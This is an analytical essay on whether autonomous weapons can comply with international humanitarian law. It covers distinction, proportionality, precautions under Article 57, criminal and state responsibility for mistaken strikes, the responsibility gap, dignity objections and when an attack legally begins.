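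Defenders of autonomous weapons concede much of this. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists ways of taking part in hostilities that a sensor would struggle to detect, such as acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, or laying a roadside bomb. It suggests a program that treats everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence otherwise. In practice, such a program would mostly hold fire until someone used a weapon. Trabucco and Heller endorse limiting autonomous weapons to categories of target that are "without question, targetable", and grant that this might make the weapons less effective.

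This is a good solution, but it doesn't refute the argument from ability, because it returns the evaluation from the weapon to whoever decides which categories are beyond question. Even the open use of weapons is not always a simple test. In some civil wars civilians carry rifles for their own protection, so a weapon would have to detect both the rifle and what it is being used for.

Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and argued that a soldier would understand the scene while a machine might identify two armed people and a third one charging. Heller argues that if the guns are obviously plastic, the task is recognising an object, which machines do well. If the mother shouts at the children to stop playing, the task is understanding a sentence, which a machine may be able to do when the soldier does not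 know the local language. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing informative, Heller accepts that a human being would be better at seeing a game and reading her fear. But he adds that a soldier who is able to see that the children are playing may still fail to, for example if he is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and is terrified of being killed.

### Weighing military advantage against civilian harm

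Applying the proportionality rule means estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage, then comparing them. Armed forces already have methods for estimating harm, and Heller thinks engineers could program those methods into a weapon. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive and hardly at all a week later, though the bridge looks the same. Even Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer whom Heller cites as a defender of autonomous weapons, thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of advantage soon.

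Comparing the two is harder still. In 2022 Winter proposed measuring both in lives, weighing those an attack would take against those it would save. Heller doubts that this is always possible. An attacker may have to compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and its crew of four. Estimating how many lives the loss of the tank would save means guessing about future battles, so using a common unit hides the difficult judgement inside a number.

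Heller's main reply is that soldiers are no better at judging proportionality, because the test is ambiguous, combat is confusing, and a cruise missile can take up to fifteen minutes to arrive after launch. He adds that some cases are easy. Against an enemy leader of bin Laden's importance, only massive civilian harm would be excessive, and at sea or in missile defence there may be no civilians to count. He also expects accurate weapons to make proportionality easier to satisfy. He says that a tiny drone able to kill one person with a few grams of explosive would always be proportionate when directed at a military objective, because the expected civilian harm would be zero.

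That last step conflates accuracy in hitting a target with accuracy in identifying one. A drone may deliver its charge to within a centimetre and still have picked the wrong person. Expected civilian harm is zero only if the drone never mistakes a civilian for its target, which the critics doubt.

The claim that soldiers are no better than machines faces a deeper problem, because nobody can show that either weighs proportionality better in the way one can for recognising tanks. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn proportionality from labelled examples when the precise labels "almost cannot exist by design". If a machine identifies a vehicle as a tank, a tester can go and look. If it classifies eleven expected deaths as not excessive for the capture of a crossroads, the tester has nothing to look at. Experienced commanders may disagree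 about the same facts, and one can only ask for reasons and decide whether they are good.

This supports the ICRC's position on delegation better than the ICRC's own arguments do. Where a rule has a correct answer, it is natural to use whatever detects that answer best. Where a rule instead requires a defensible weighing of one thing against another, it seems to need somebody who does the weighing and can defend it. The Japanese legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen also quotes, objects that the "reasonable military commander" standard is a product of history, and that the law could adapt it to computers. States could make that change by agreement or through their practice, but under the current standard an attack is still judged by what a reasonable commander would have done.

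### Does Article 57 require a human analyst?

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, gives the fullest legal answer to the argument that the rules require a human being. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out, and that a weapon may one day do it as well as people or better. He accepts that the technology of 2020 was incapable of human-like judgement, so his point is about the law alone. He thinks weapons that use AI should be held to the "best application possible" of the law, not the best that is humanly possible.

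Jensen goes through the article clause by clause. The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" was controversial when states negotiated the Protocol. Switzerland complained that it could burden junior soldiers with senior officers' responsibilities, but a very large majority wanted one provision to cover everyone from headquarters to close combat. Jensen reads it as covering commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle and the people who develop and approve those weapons. He sees no legal bar to weapons verifying targets, only a technical question of whether they can. He argues that the rule on the choice of weapons is the same for swords and robots. On the duty to cancel an attack, he notes that a soldier cannot recall a shell either, and says that an autonomous weapon must be able to break off an attack based on evidence it receives or gathers. Under the last clause, an attacker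 who can choose between similar targets must pick the one least dangerous to civilians. Jensen grants that this inherently requires judgement, and concludes that a weapon's legal review would have to show that it could make such choices correctly.

He also denies that states have accepted a requirement of human judgement. At the Geneva talks in 2019, Greece and Germany said that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets, while the United Kingdom said that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said the same year that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Ney thought that the treaties aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that human control is useful only so far as it serves those aims.

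Jensen is right that the article does not explicitly require a human analyst. But in 1977 only people could do the analysis, so the drafters had no reason to specify one, and their silence is weak evidence either way. The phrase "those who plan or decide" also weakens his argument. In the history he recounts, the drafters extended the duty to more and more people. Everyone he names is a person, except in one sentence where he includes the weapon itself among those who execute attacks and bear responsibility. That sentence is hard to reconcile with the premise, which other defenders of these weapons accept, that a machine is not an agent.

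Jensen's position also keeps more human judgement than it first appears to. Somebody must review the weapon, and a commander must decide to use it in this place on this day. The ICRC also asks that a person conclude that the attack is lawful. Jensen would let the commander conclude instead that the weapon can reliably judge whether it is lawful. For a submarine in open water, the two conclusions are nearly the same. They differ when a weapon must assess proportionality in a town, because the commander would have to trust the weapon's assessment without knowing what it would weigh, and there is no record of correct answers on which to base that trust.

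### The comparison with real soldiers

Even if critics show what machines cannot do, they still have to say what the alternative is. Trabucco and Heller complain that both sides agree machines should be compared with human soldiers, but that the debate then examines only the machines. It rarely includes studies of how well soldiers identify targets.

A 2018 study found that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties and 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear all make it harder to identify targets. A tank gunner has to look for targets while operating the gun and listening to the commander, and this divided attention makes identification less accurate. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy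 also tend to identify what they see as the enemy. In experiments by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

Their most telling case comes from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had come under attack. The soldiers took them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one person and injured four, all of them between six and seventeen years old.

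A machine would have had some advantages here, since it would not have been afraid and carrying a gun would not have led it to mistake other things for guns. The soldiers went wrong partly because they reasoned from the earlier attacks, which is the kind of awareness of context that the critics want soldiers to use. Suchman (2016), an anthropologist of technology, makes situational awareness a condition of lawful autonomous action, whether people or machines are acting, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. On that view the soldiers also failed the condition, which supports Trabucco and Heller's demand that the same test apply to people and machines.

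The wartime statistics support it less well than they seem to. Friendly fire made up such a large share of American vehicle losses in 1991 partly because everything else destroyed only eight vehicles. The share would have been much smaller against a stronger enemy, even if American gunners had made as many mistakes. Comparing soldiers with machines requires knowing how often soldiers misidentify the vehicles and people they look at, and neither this figure nor the one for Afghanistan shows that.

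Heller's later article criticises opponents of autonomous weapons more generally for comparing the weapons with an imaginary human who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does what reason recommends, when no real soldier is like that. From this and the pace of technical progress, he concludes that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers do. His criticism of the comparison is persuasive, but his conclusion is a forecast, and *Beyond the Ban* was more careful. It said that nobody could conclusively tell whether machines or soldiers would do better without the necessary research, though it expected machines to do better eventually in at least some combat situations. It proposed that, for each rule, researchers identify the mental tasks involved, measure machines and soldiers on them, estimate how each might improve, and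 map the situations in which one or the other does better.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The figures cited in the legal debate come from commercial products. Heller takes them from Winter's article but rejects its conclusion. A system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people. PatScan, a security product that checks people walking through a doorway or turnstile, recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty.

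These tests show that software can recognise clothes and guns under good conditions. In a war, a person may be half hidden behind a wall, far away, in smoke, or wearing a captured uniform. The ICRC stresses that an enemy will also try to cause mistakes through hacking, false sensor signals or disguise, which makes any autonomous weapon less reliable in war than in peacetime. The consumer goods photographed for the tests were not disguised. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes claims about software's ability to handle uniforms and surrender that go well beyond the doorway case, but the error rates in its main worked example are assumptions.

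Even if a weapon were right 95 per cent of the time in battle, both about armed fighters and about everyone else, the share of civilians among the people it selected would depend on where it was used. If a commander released it in a town where 20 people in every 1,000 were armed fighters, it would select 19 of the fighters and 5 per cent of the other 980 people, which is 49. Nearly three quarters of the people it selected would be civilians. On a front line where 900 people in every 1,000 were fighters, the same weapon would select 855 fighters and 5 civilians.

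Soldiers with the same error rate who shot everyone they took for a fighter would do just as badly in the town, so the calculation is not a reason to prefer people to machines as such. It does show that a single accuracy score is not enough to determine whether a weapon complies with the law, because the lawful and unlawful uses differ mainly in where the weapon is used, and a person chooses the place.

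### Choosing the less harmful weapon

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses one example to argue that the law may sometimes oblige an attacker to use an autonomous weapon. In the example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous armed drone, which recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone is expected to kill all the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The duty to minimise civilian harm therefore obliges the attacker to use the drone.

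One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone aims at the cleaner, and the law forbids making civilians the object of attack. The article replies that the drone has no aims. The attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and the cleaner's death is an expected side effect in each case. This reply holds if sending the drone counts as one attack on one building. But the ICRC holds that each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or an object, that is a separate attack. On that view the attacker has launched several attacks, a few of which will strike only a civilian, and it is harder to call those deaths incidental. The dispute depends on what counts as an attack, which the Protocol's definition leaves open.

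A practical objection is that the example leaves out a third option, a drone with a human operator. If the drone can find people with mops, it can probably send a picture of them to an operator, who could refuse to fire. If the communications link failed inside the building, or the delay would let the commanders escape, the choice would be as the article describes it. Otherwise, the duty to minimise harm that favours the drone over the bomb also favours giving the drone an operator.

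The same applies to the comparison with soldiers in general. A tired recruit may well be worse than a machine at telling a sickle from a rifle, and a commander who has such a machine should use it to check what the recruit thinks he sees. That justifies adding the machine, but removing the person would require evidence that the machine does better alone than the two do together. Neither the friendly-fire figures nor the doorway tests make that comparison. However, an operator who approves every proposal by reflex would add nothing, and one who overrules a good machine out of fear would make things worse.

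*Double Elevation*, a paper on technology and war, objects to the comparison itself. It argues that if lawyers treat judgement as something reducible to an algorithm, law ends up serving the mechanisation of war. The objection has some force for proportionality, which has no score and so would be left out of a comparison based on scores. It is less convincing in the case of the girls with the sickles. Whether they were holding guns was a factual question, and anything that helped the soldiers answer it correctly would have served the law.

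## Why responsibility for force must stay with people

In November 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One requires people to keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The *Final report* (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, 2019) also lists a principle that ties accountability to "a responsible chain of human command and control", and another against treating the technology as though it were human. Responsibility was easier to agree on than how people and machines should interact, which states still argue about. Article 36 (2019) noted that the experts had finished all but one of the principles by the end of 2018. They added the one on human-machine interaction in 2019.

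Declaring that a person must be accountable because a machine cannot be does not ensure that anyone is. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, therefore distinguishes people's responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, which nobody disputes, from whether anyone could in practice hold them responsible for a violation. That is much less clear, and the Geneva talks have given it less attention. Holding someone responsible requires a rule that the person's conduct broke, evidence of who did what, and a court or government willing to pursue the matter.

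It is harder to keep people responsible when a weapon hits something its users did not mean to attack. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagined a weapon that its users had set to attack tanks but that hit a bus full of civilians. Suppose a captain launches a loitering munition to search a stretch of road for four hours, with a target profile for the long, heavy vehicles the enemy uses to move troops. In the third hour, a bus carrying forty villagers matches the profile, and the weapon destroys it. The weapon has not malfunctioned, because its designers built it to strike whatever matched the profile.

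### The state

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers widely treat as customary law, holds a state responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. Bo and colleagues explain that such an act requires conduct that breaches one of the state's obligations and is attributable to the state. Attribution is easy here because the captain is a soldier. It would be harder for a private software company, whose conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own.

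It is less obvious whether there was a breach. The rules on state responsibility do not require fault, so the answer depends on which rule of IHL the captain may have broken. Some lawyers read the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" as covering only deliberate attacks, so on their reading the strike on the bus was not a breach. Others hold that an attacker who is indifferent to whether the target is civilian breaches the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The proportionality rule is of little help, because the captain expected no civilian harm.

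The duty to verify targets fits the case best. If villagers took that road to market every Thursday and nobody asked them, the state probably breached the duty before the bus set out. If the captain asked and learned that the buses had stopped months earlier, there may have been no breach.

States disagree about responsibility for accidents. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or an equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction or another unexpected outcome caused them. The positions are closer than they look, because the Swiss one also applies only to unlawful acts. Neither resolves the case of the bus, where the weapon worked as designed and the mistake was the captain's choice of where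 to send it, or a profile that matched both buses and troop carriers.

That last mistake could make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review it carried out years earlier. States party to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, and they may have failed in that duty if their reviewers never asked what else would match the profile. States rarely invoke such a failure by itself, because nobody has been hurt by it yet, and they need not publish their reviews.

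State responsibility is the broadest of the legal routes. It covers omissions as well as acts, and it applies even if no one can establish which of a dozen officers and engineers made the decisive error. A state that commits a breach must make full reparation. But it can pay compensation for the bus without naming anyone who did wrong, which will seem inadequate to anyone who thinks a person should answer for the forty deaths.

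### The captain

To convict the captain of a war crime, a court would have to find both an unlawful attack and the required state of mind. Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians that a person commits "wilfully". The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge". Under the Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The table applies the analysis by Bo and colleagues to the captain.

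| The captain's state of mind at launch | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weapon to hit buses | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain that it would hit civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Saw a serious risk to civilians and launched anyway | War crime, on the reading of the ICRC and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Probably not, though lawyers disagree |
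| Never thought of buses, though a careful officer would have | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Had no way of foreseeing a bus | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

Most real cases would probably fall in the third and fourth rows. Few officers want to kill bus passengers, but many might launch a weapon knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga that foreseeing and accepting a risk is not enough. Even a court that accepted this standard might acquit. In an earlier article, which the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises, Bo argued that working with automation changes the conditions in which people think, so they would often not meet this lower standard either.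 An operator who trusts the machine does not foresee the risk and so cannot accept it.

The threshold also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a risk that many people share. Suppose that each launch has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A captain who launches one weapon is not aware that civilians will die. A general who approves 200 launches can be about 98 per cent sure that at least one will hit civilians, and should expect about four to do so. But a court would be unlikely to convict the general of directing attacks at civilians on that basis alone, because anyone who runs a long bombing campaign can be similarly sure that some strikes will hit civilians.

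A further obstacle is that neither treaty has a separate war crime of failing to distinguish between military and civilian targets. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have dealt with indiscriminate attacks under the crime of attacking civilians. Bo thinks this is an awkward fit, because that crime involves aiming at civilians, and someone who attacks indiscriminately may not be aiming at anything in particular.

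Suppose a drone feed shows the captain the bus a minute before the strike, and the captain does nothing. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in either treaty, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the captain committed the attack by omission. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but delegates drafting the Rome Statute dropped a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on one. Even where omissions count, the accused must have been able to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) reports Bo's conclusion that people can be responsible in this way only if they are able to supervise and halt the weapon, and that a treaty should require that ability.

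She is right that nobody can be guilty of failing to stop a weapon that cannot be stopped. Without a treaty rule, the law gives officers a reason to prefer such weapons, because an officer with an abort key has a duty to use it. But launching the weapon is still an act, and choosing an unstoppable weapon for a road with civilian traffic may itself be the wrong that a court should examine.

The engineers who wrote the profile are harder to prosecute. A person who aids a war crime can be far from it in time and place, but the Rome Statute requires that they helped for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who forgot about buses had no such purpose. A prosecutor must also link the engineer's work to an armed conflict, which may be impossible if it was finished in peacetime.

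Some countries punish a few war crimes committed through negligence, and ordinary offences under American law could cover some careless killings in war. Elsewhere the captain might face disciplinary measures. We can only guess how courts would treat such cases. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system.

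### The captain's superiors

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round the problem of intent, because a prosecutor need not prove that the commander knew of the crimes. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them and failed to exercise proper control.

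But if the captain was merely careless, the captain committed no war crime, so there was none for the colonel to have known about or to answer for. The lower standard for superiors therefore helps only when a subordinate has met the higher one. It would help if the captain had watched the bus approach and deliberately let the weapon strike, in a legal system that treats this as a crime, and if the colonel should have known that the captain did such things.

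Some lawyers have suggested treating the weapon as the subordinate. However, a crime requires a guilty mind, which a weapon lacks, and the suggestion conflicts with the guiding principle against treating these systems as human. A court that adopted it anyway would have to decide what "effective control" over a weapon means. Bo and colleagues cite a proposal that it should involve constant real-time monitoring, with the power to correct or abort. Under that proposal, a captain's weapon that nobody could contact would also fall outside the doctrine because the captain would lack effective control.

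Commanders also have their own duty under Additional Protocol I to prevent breaches. According to Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, they fail in that duty when they order the use of a weapon that they know cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. This describes the colonel's conduct better than a theory in which the weapon commits the crime, though it also requires that the colonel knew the weapon was unreliable.

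### The responsibility gap

States could fix much of this by rewriting criminal law, for instance by making reckless attacks a war crime everywhere. But some philosophers have described a problem that new laws would not solve. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called it the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets in ways their makers cannot predict. The argument goes as follows.

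1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the civilians it kills.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they could have controlled or foreseen it.
3. Nobody can control or foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will attack, which excludes its programmers and the officer who launched it.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would mean nothing.
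5. Therefore nobody can fairly be held responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Premise 3 is false for the weapon that hit the bus, because someone wrote the profile, someone could have tested it on buses, and the captain chose the road. A more sophisticated weapon that has learned to identify enemy vehicles, instead of using a profile someone wrote, is closer to what Sparrow had in mind.

Even then there is a good reply to premise 2. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies it to Sparrow's example, in which a commander activates a weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander controlled whether to activate it and knew that an autonomous system might make mistakes, and did not need to foresee that particular death to be responsible for it. People accept this reasoning about drunk drivers, who may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road but are to blame because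 they chose to drive. Using a weapon near civilians is a worse decision the more unpredictable the weapon is, so unpredictability seems to increase the blame.

Whether a person is to blame depends on what they knew. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) distinguishes reckless people, who foresee harm and do nothing to prevent it, from negligent people, who never consider it. It also holds that people are blameworthy only if they understood their situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. A captain whose manual stated that the weapon never confuses buses with troop carriers did not understand the situation, so the blame should move to whoever approved the manual, though in practice it may not. Bo cites research on air crashes in which investigators kept blaming pilots as automated systems took over control of the aircraft. *Meaningful human command* (2023) uses the researcher Madeleine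 Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who takes the blame for a failure that others caused.

People will still sometimes die even though everyone behaved reasonably. Heller replies that this is nothing new. When a normally reliable cruise missile goes astray, or a soldier fires at a vehicle he honestly mistakes for a tank, nobody is a criminal. Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike that kills civilians can leave everyone involved convinced that someone else was at fault. The analyst blames the commander's pressure for a low estimate, and the commander blames the analyst's estimate. Adding software involves more people who can shift blame in this way.

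Heller's comparison rebuts the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody can answer for their mistakes, since the same reasoning would make cruise missiles wrong too. But the gap in responsibility could still be larger for autonomous weapons. Comparing the gaps would require knowing how often investigators can trace each kind of weapon's mistakes to somebody's bad decision. This might be harder with autonomous weapons, because some software cannot be explained, or easier, because they can keep digital logs and soldiers' memories are unreliable.

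The reply about choosing to launch is weakest on explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms, distinguishes having no one to blame from having no one who can say why a decision was made. The captain can explain why the weapon was over that road, but if the weapon learned its own criteria, the captain may be unable to explain why it selected the bus and let a lorry pass. The villagers could reasonably think they were owed that explanation too.

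### Killing without anyone considering it

Someone could object to autonomous weapons even if a person were responsible for every wrongful strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list human dignity as an argument separate from compliance with IHL and accountability. In its simplest form, the argument is that a person should not be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that taking a life requires human judgement, much as a trial does, and that killing without it is arbitrary. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines, which are neither moral nor mortal, should not have the power of life and death over people. The ICRC held in a 2018 report on the ethics of autonomous weapons that how a person comes to be killed matters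 as well as whether they are killed, and that delegating the decision to machines undermines the dignity of both soldiers and civilians.

One objection to the dignity argument is that armies have for more than a century killed people they never saw. A gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, artillery and most bombing violate it. If someone need only consider the attack as a whole, a commander who studies a road for days before launching an autonomous weapon has respected the victims' dignity. The analogy with a trial is also weak for soldiers, because IHL allows attacks on them for being combatants, whatever they have personally done, and even while they are asleep.

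Defenders of the argument can reply that a shell lands where the gunner sent it, whereas an autonomous weapon picks out one person and not the next, and that there is something degrading in being picked out by a sensor pattern. This is a difference, but it is doubtful that it is enough to support the argument. Nobody considered the man killed by the shell as an individual either, and he might well have preferred a weapon that spared his neighbours.

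A stronger version of the argument concerns mercy, since people sometimes spare those they may lawfully kill. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves describes seeing a German soldier in his bath through a telescopic sight. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The story shows that a person can hesitate to kill where the law does not require it, though the hesitation may not save the target. A weapon that kills every lawful target it finds removes even the chance of mercy, but that chance is already absent when a gunner fires at people he cannot see.

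The dignity argument therefore works best as an objection to weapons that select people, and gives little reason to object to Phalanx or a weapon that hunts empty radar vehicles. It gives a reason to regret the use of artillery as well, but supporters of the argument could accept this, because a reason against a practice need not be strong enough to forbid it.

### Whether responsibility needs a late decision

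A person who lays a mine or poisons a well is responsible for the harm it causes, even months later. In such cases, criminal courts consider what was foreseeable. According to Bo, they would probably do the same for autonomous weapons, including what the developers could foresee. *Meaningful human command* goes further and proposes "advance control directives" as a way to make people morally and legally responsible for these weapons, which assumes that a decision made beforehand can be enough for this.

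Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, welcomed the March draft of the Geneva text for keeping the clause on machines, but insisted that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The captain had enough control over the profile, the road and the four hours to make the launch blameworthy. The ICRC's 2018 report asked for a sufficiently direct and close connection between the user's intention and the eventual consequences. This differs from the proximity claim, because a connection can be close without being recent. A commander who launches at an armoured column in an empty desert two hours before the strike is more closely connected to the result than an operator who approves an unexplained mark on a screen two seconds before it.

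A long delay between launching a weapon and its attack makes it easier to behave badly, but it does not make anyone less responsible. A captain who launches a weapon that will operate for four hours has to consider the buses running that afternoon. If the weapon could stay in place for a month, the captain would have to consider refugees, a ceasefire and the harvest, and could not plausibly foresee them all. The captain would still be to blame for failing to foresee them, because no one should launch a weapon for longer than anyone could predict its surroundings.

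The dignity argument depends more on timing, at least in the version that requires someone to consider each victim. With a weapon that searches for its own targets, nobody can consider the victim until the weapon has found one, so this would have to happen close to the attack. But that is because the victim is unknown at launch. Officers planning an attack on a particular enemy general may think about him for weeks, which would meet the requirement long before the strike.

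The remaining kind of responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes an "active responsibility gap", in which no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. Between the launch and the strike, nobody had a chance to save the passengers on the bus. An officer with a video feed and an abort key would have had that chance, and could later have been blamed for not taking it. The reason to want someone watching is that the passengers might have lived, since the captain would have been answerable for the launch either way.

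## When an attack begins and ends

To tell whether a judgement is close in time to an attack, one must know when the attack happens. With a rifle this is clear, because the decision, the shot and the wound come within a second or two of each other. With a weapon that searches for its own targets, they can be hours apart, and lawyers disagree about how much of that time counts as the attack.

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition at 10:00 to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for air-defence radars for up to six hours. Like a Harpy, it compares any radar emission it detects with a stored library of enemy signatures and dives on the first match. It finds nothing for five and a half hours. At 15:30 an enemy crew turns on its radar, and the munition destroys the radar a minute later.

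| Moment | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Years earlier | Engineers build the seeker and the signature library |
| Legal review | Before the weapon enters service | Lawyers assess whether armed forces could use it lawfully |
| Mission planning | The evening before | Staff officers choose the area, the six hours and the types of radar |
| Activation | 10:00 | The commander releases the munition |
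| Detection | 15:30 | The munition picks up an emission and matches it to the library |
| Engagement | Seconds later | The munition dives on the radar |
| Impact | 15:31 | The warhead explodes |

People act at the first four moments, and the weapon acts alone at the last three. If the attack begins at 10:00, a commander who thinks carefully just before releasing the munition has made a judgement immediately before the attack. If it begins at 15:30, the same judgement came five and a half hours early. The legal start of the attack does not determine whether the judgement was good enough, since the people living beside the radar are in the same danger either way. But it affects who owes which duty, and when, because many rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to "attacks".

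### Finding the start

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify when an attack starts or ends. In the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) set out two ways to determine when an attack starts. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be at 10:00, because every radar in the area is at risk from then on, or when the munition identifies a particular radar as a potential target, or when it selects that radar to strike. The test gives no firm answer because danger increases gradually. If a crew's radar is off at 10:00, this munition does not threaten them until someone turns the radar on, but they are still less safe than if nobody had launched it.

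The other way is to date the attack from the human act that sets events going. Under the 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as a soldier places a mine, before any vehicle drives over it. Activation is the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues allow one possible exception, for weapons that someone activates far away and which start searching only on arrival. If the commander's launch site were an hour's flight from the search area, the attack might begin at 11:00.

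Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects to treating a Harpy as a kind of mine, because a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it, while a Harpy searches and compares. This difference seems unimportant for deciding when an attack begins, since in both cases no person acts after the weapon is laid or launched. The analogy is weaker on location, because someone who lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode, while the commander knows only that the Harpy will strike somewhere in 400 square kilometres.

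Other lawyers put the start much later. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, holds that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target, which in the example means around 15:30. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, suggested that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all", and that a single firing might be only one part of an attack.

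The commander has duties at 10:00 even if releasing the munition is not an attack, because Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and people plan attacks before they begin. Under the British military manual, which Sari follows here, this covers anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack. That includes the staff officers who drew the search area and the commander who released the munition, regardless of when the attack starts. At 15:30, if the munition has no communications link, nobody has any discretion left.

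### What the commander owes at 10:00 and at 15:30

When an attack starts is a separate question from how many attacks there are. Suppose a commander releases eight munitions together, each of which can strike only once because it destroys itself. On the broadest reading, the commander has launched one attack, which begins at activation and covers the whole search. On the narrowest, each engagement is a separate attack that begins when the munition engages. The ICRC takes a position between the two, counting each engagement as a separate attack but dating all of them from activation.

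| Reading | At 10:00 | At 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, from activation to the end of the search | Assess the operation as a whole | Cancel or suspend if a problem becomes apparent |
| A separate attack for each engagement, all beginning at activation | Assess every strike that could happen anywhere in the area during the six hours | Cancel or suspend if a problem becomes apparent |
| A separate attack for each engagement, beginning at the engagement | Plan the strikes, and arrange for someone or something to assess each one | Verify this radar and weigh the harm to the people around it |

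A commander could not carry out the assessment in the middle row literally. An area of 20 by 20 kilometres contains 400 one-kilometre squares, which over six hours makes 2,400 combinations of place and hour in which a radar might come on, too many to study one by one. A commander could still cover them all with a general finding, for instance that the area is uninhabited desert and that only enemy radars transmit the signatures in the library. If the area includes a town, the commander cannot make such a finding and has to shrink the area, shorten the search or choose another weapon.

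The ICRC dates attacks with autonomous weapons from activation partly because it holds that only people may assess them. By definition, no person intervenes after activation, so the assessments have to come first. Sari replies that this conclusion about timing rests on the assumption that only people may assess, and has no basis in the law of targeting itself. He is right that the ICRC infers when an attack starts from who must judge it. But the ICRC could drop its claim about when attacks start and keep most of its position, because a commander planning an attack for 15:30 already has duties at 10:00.

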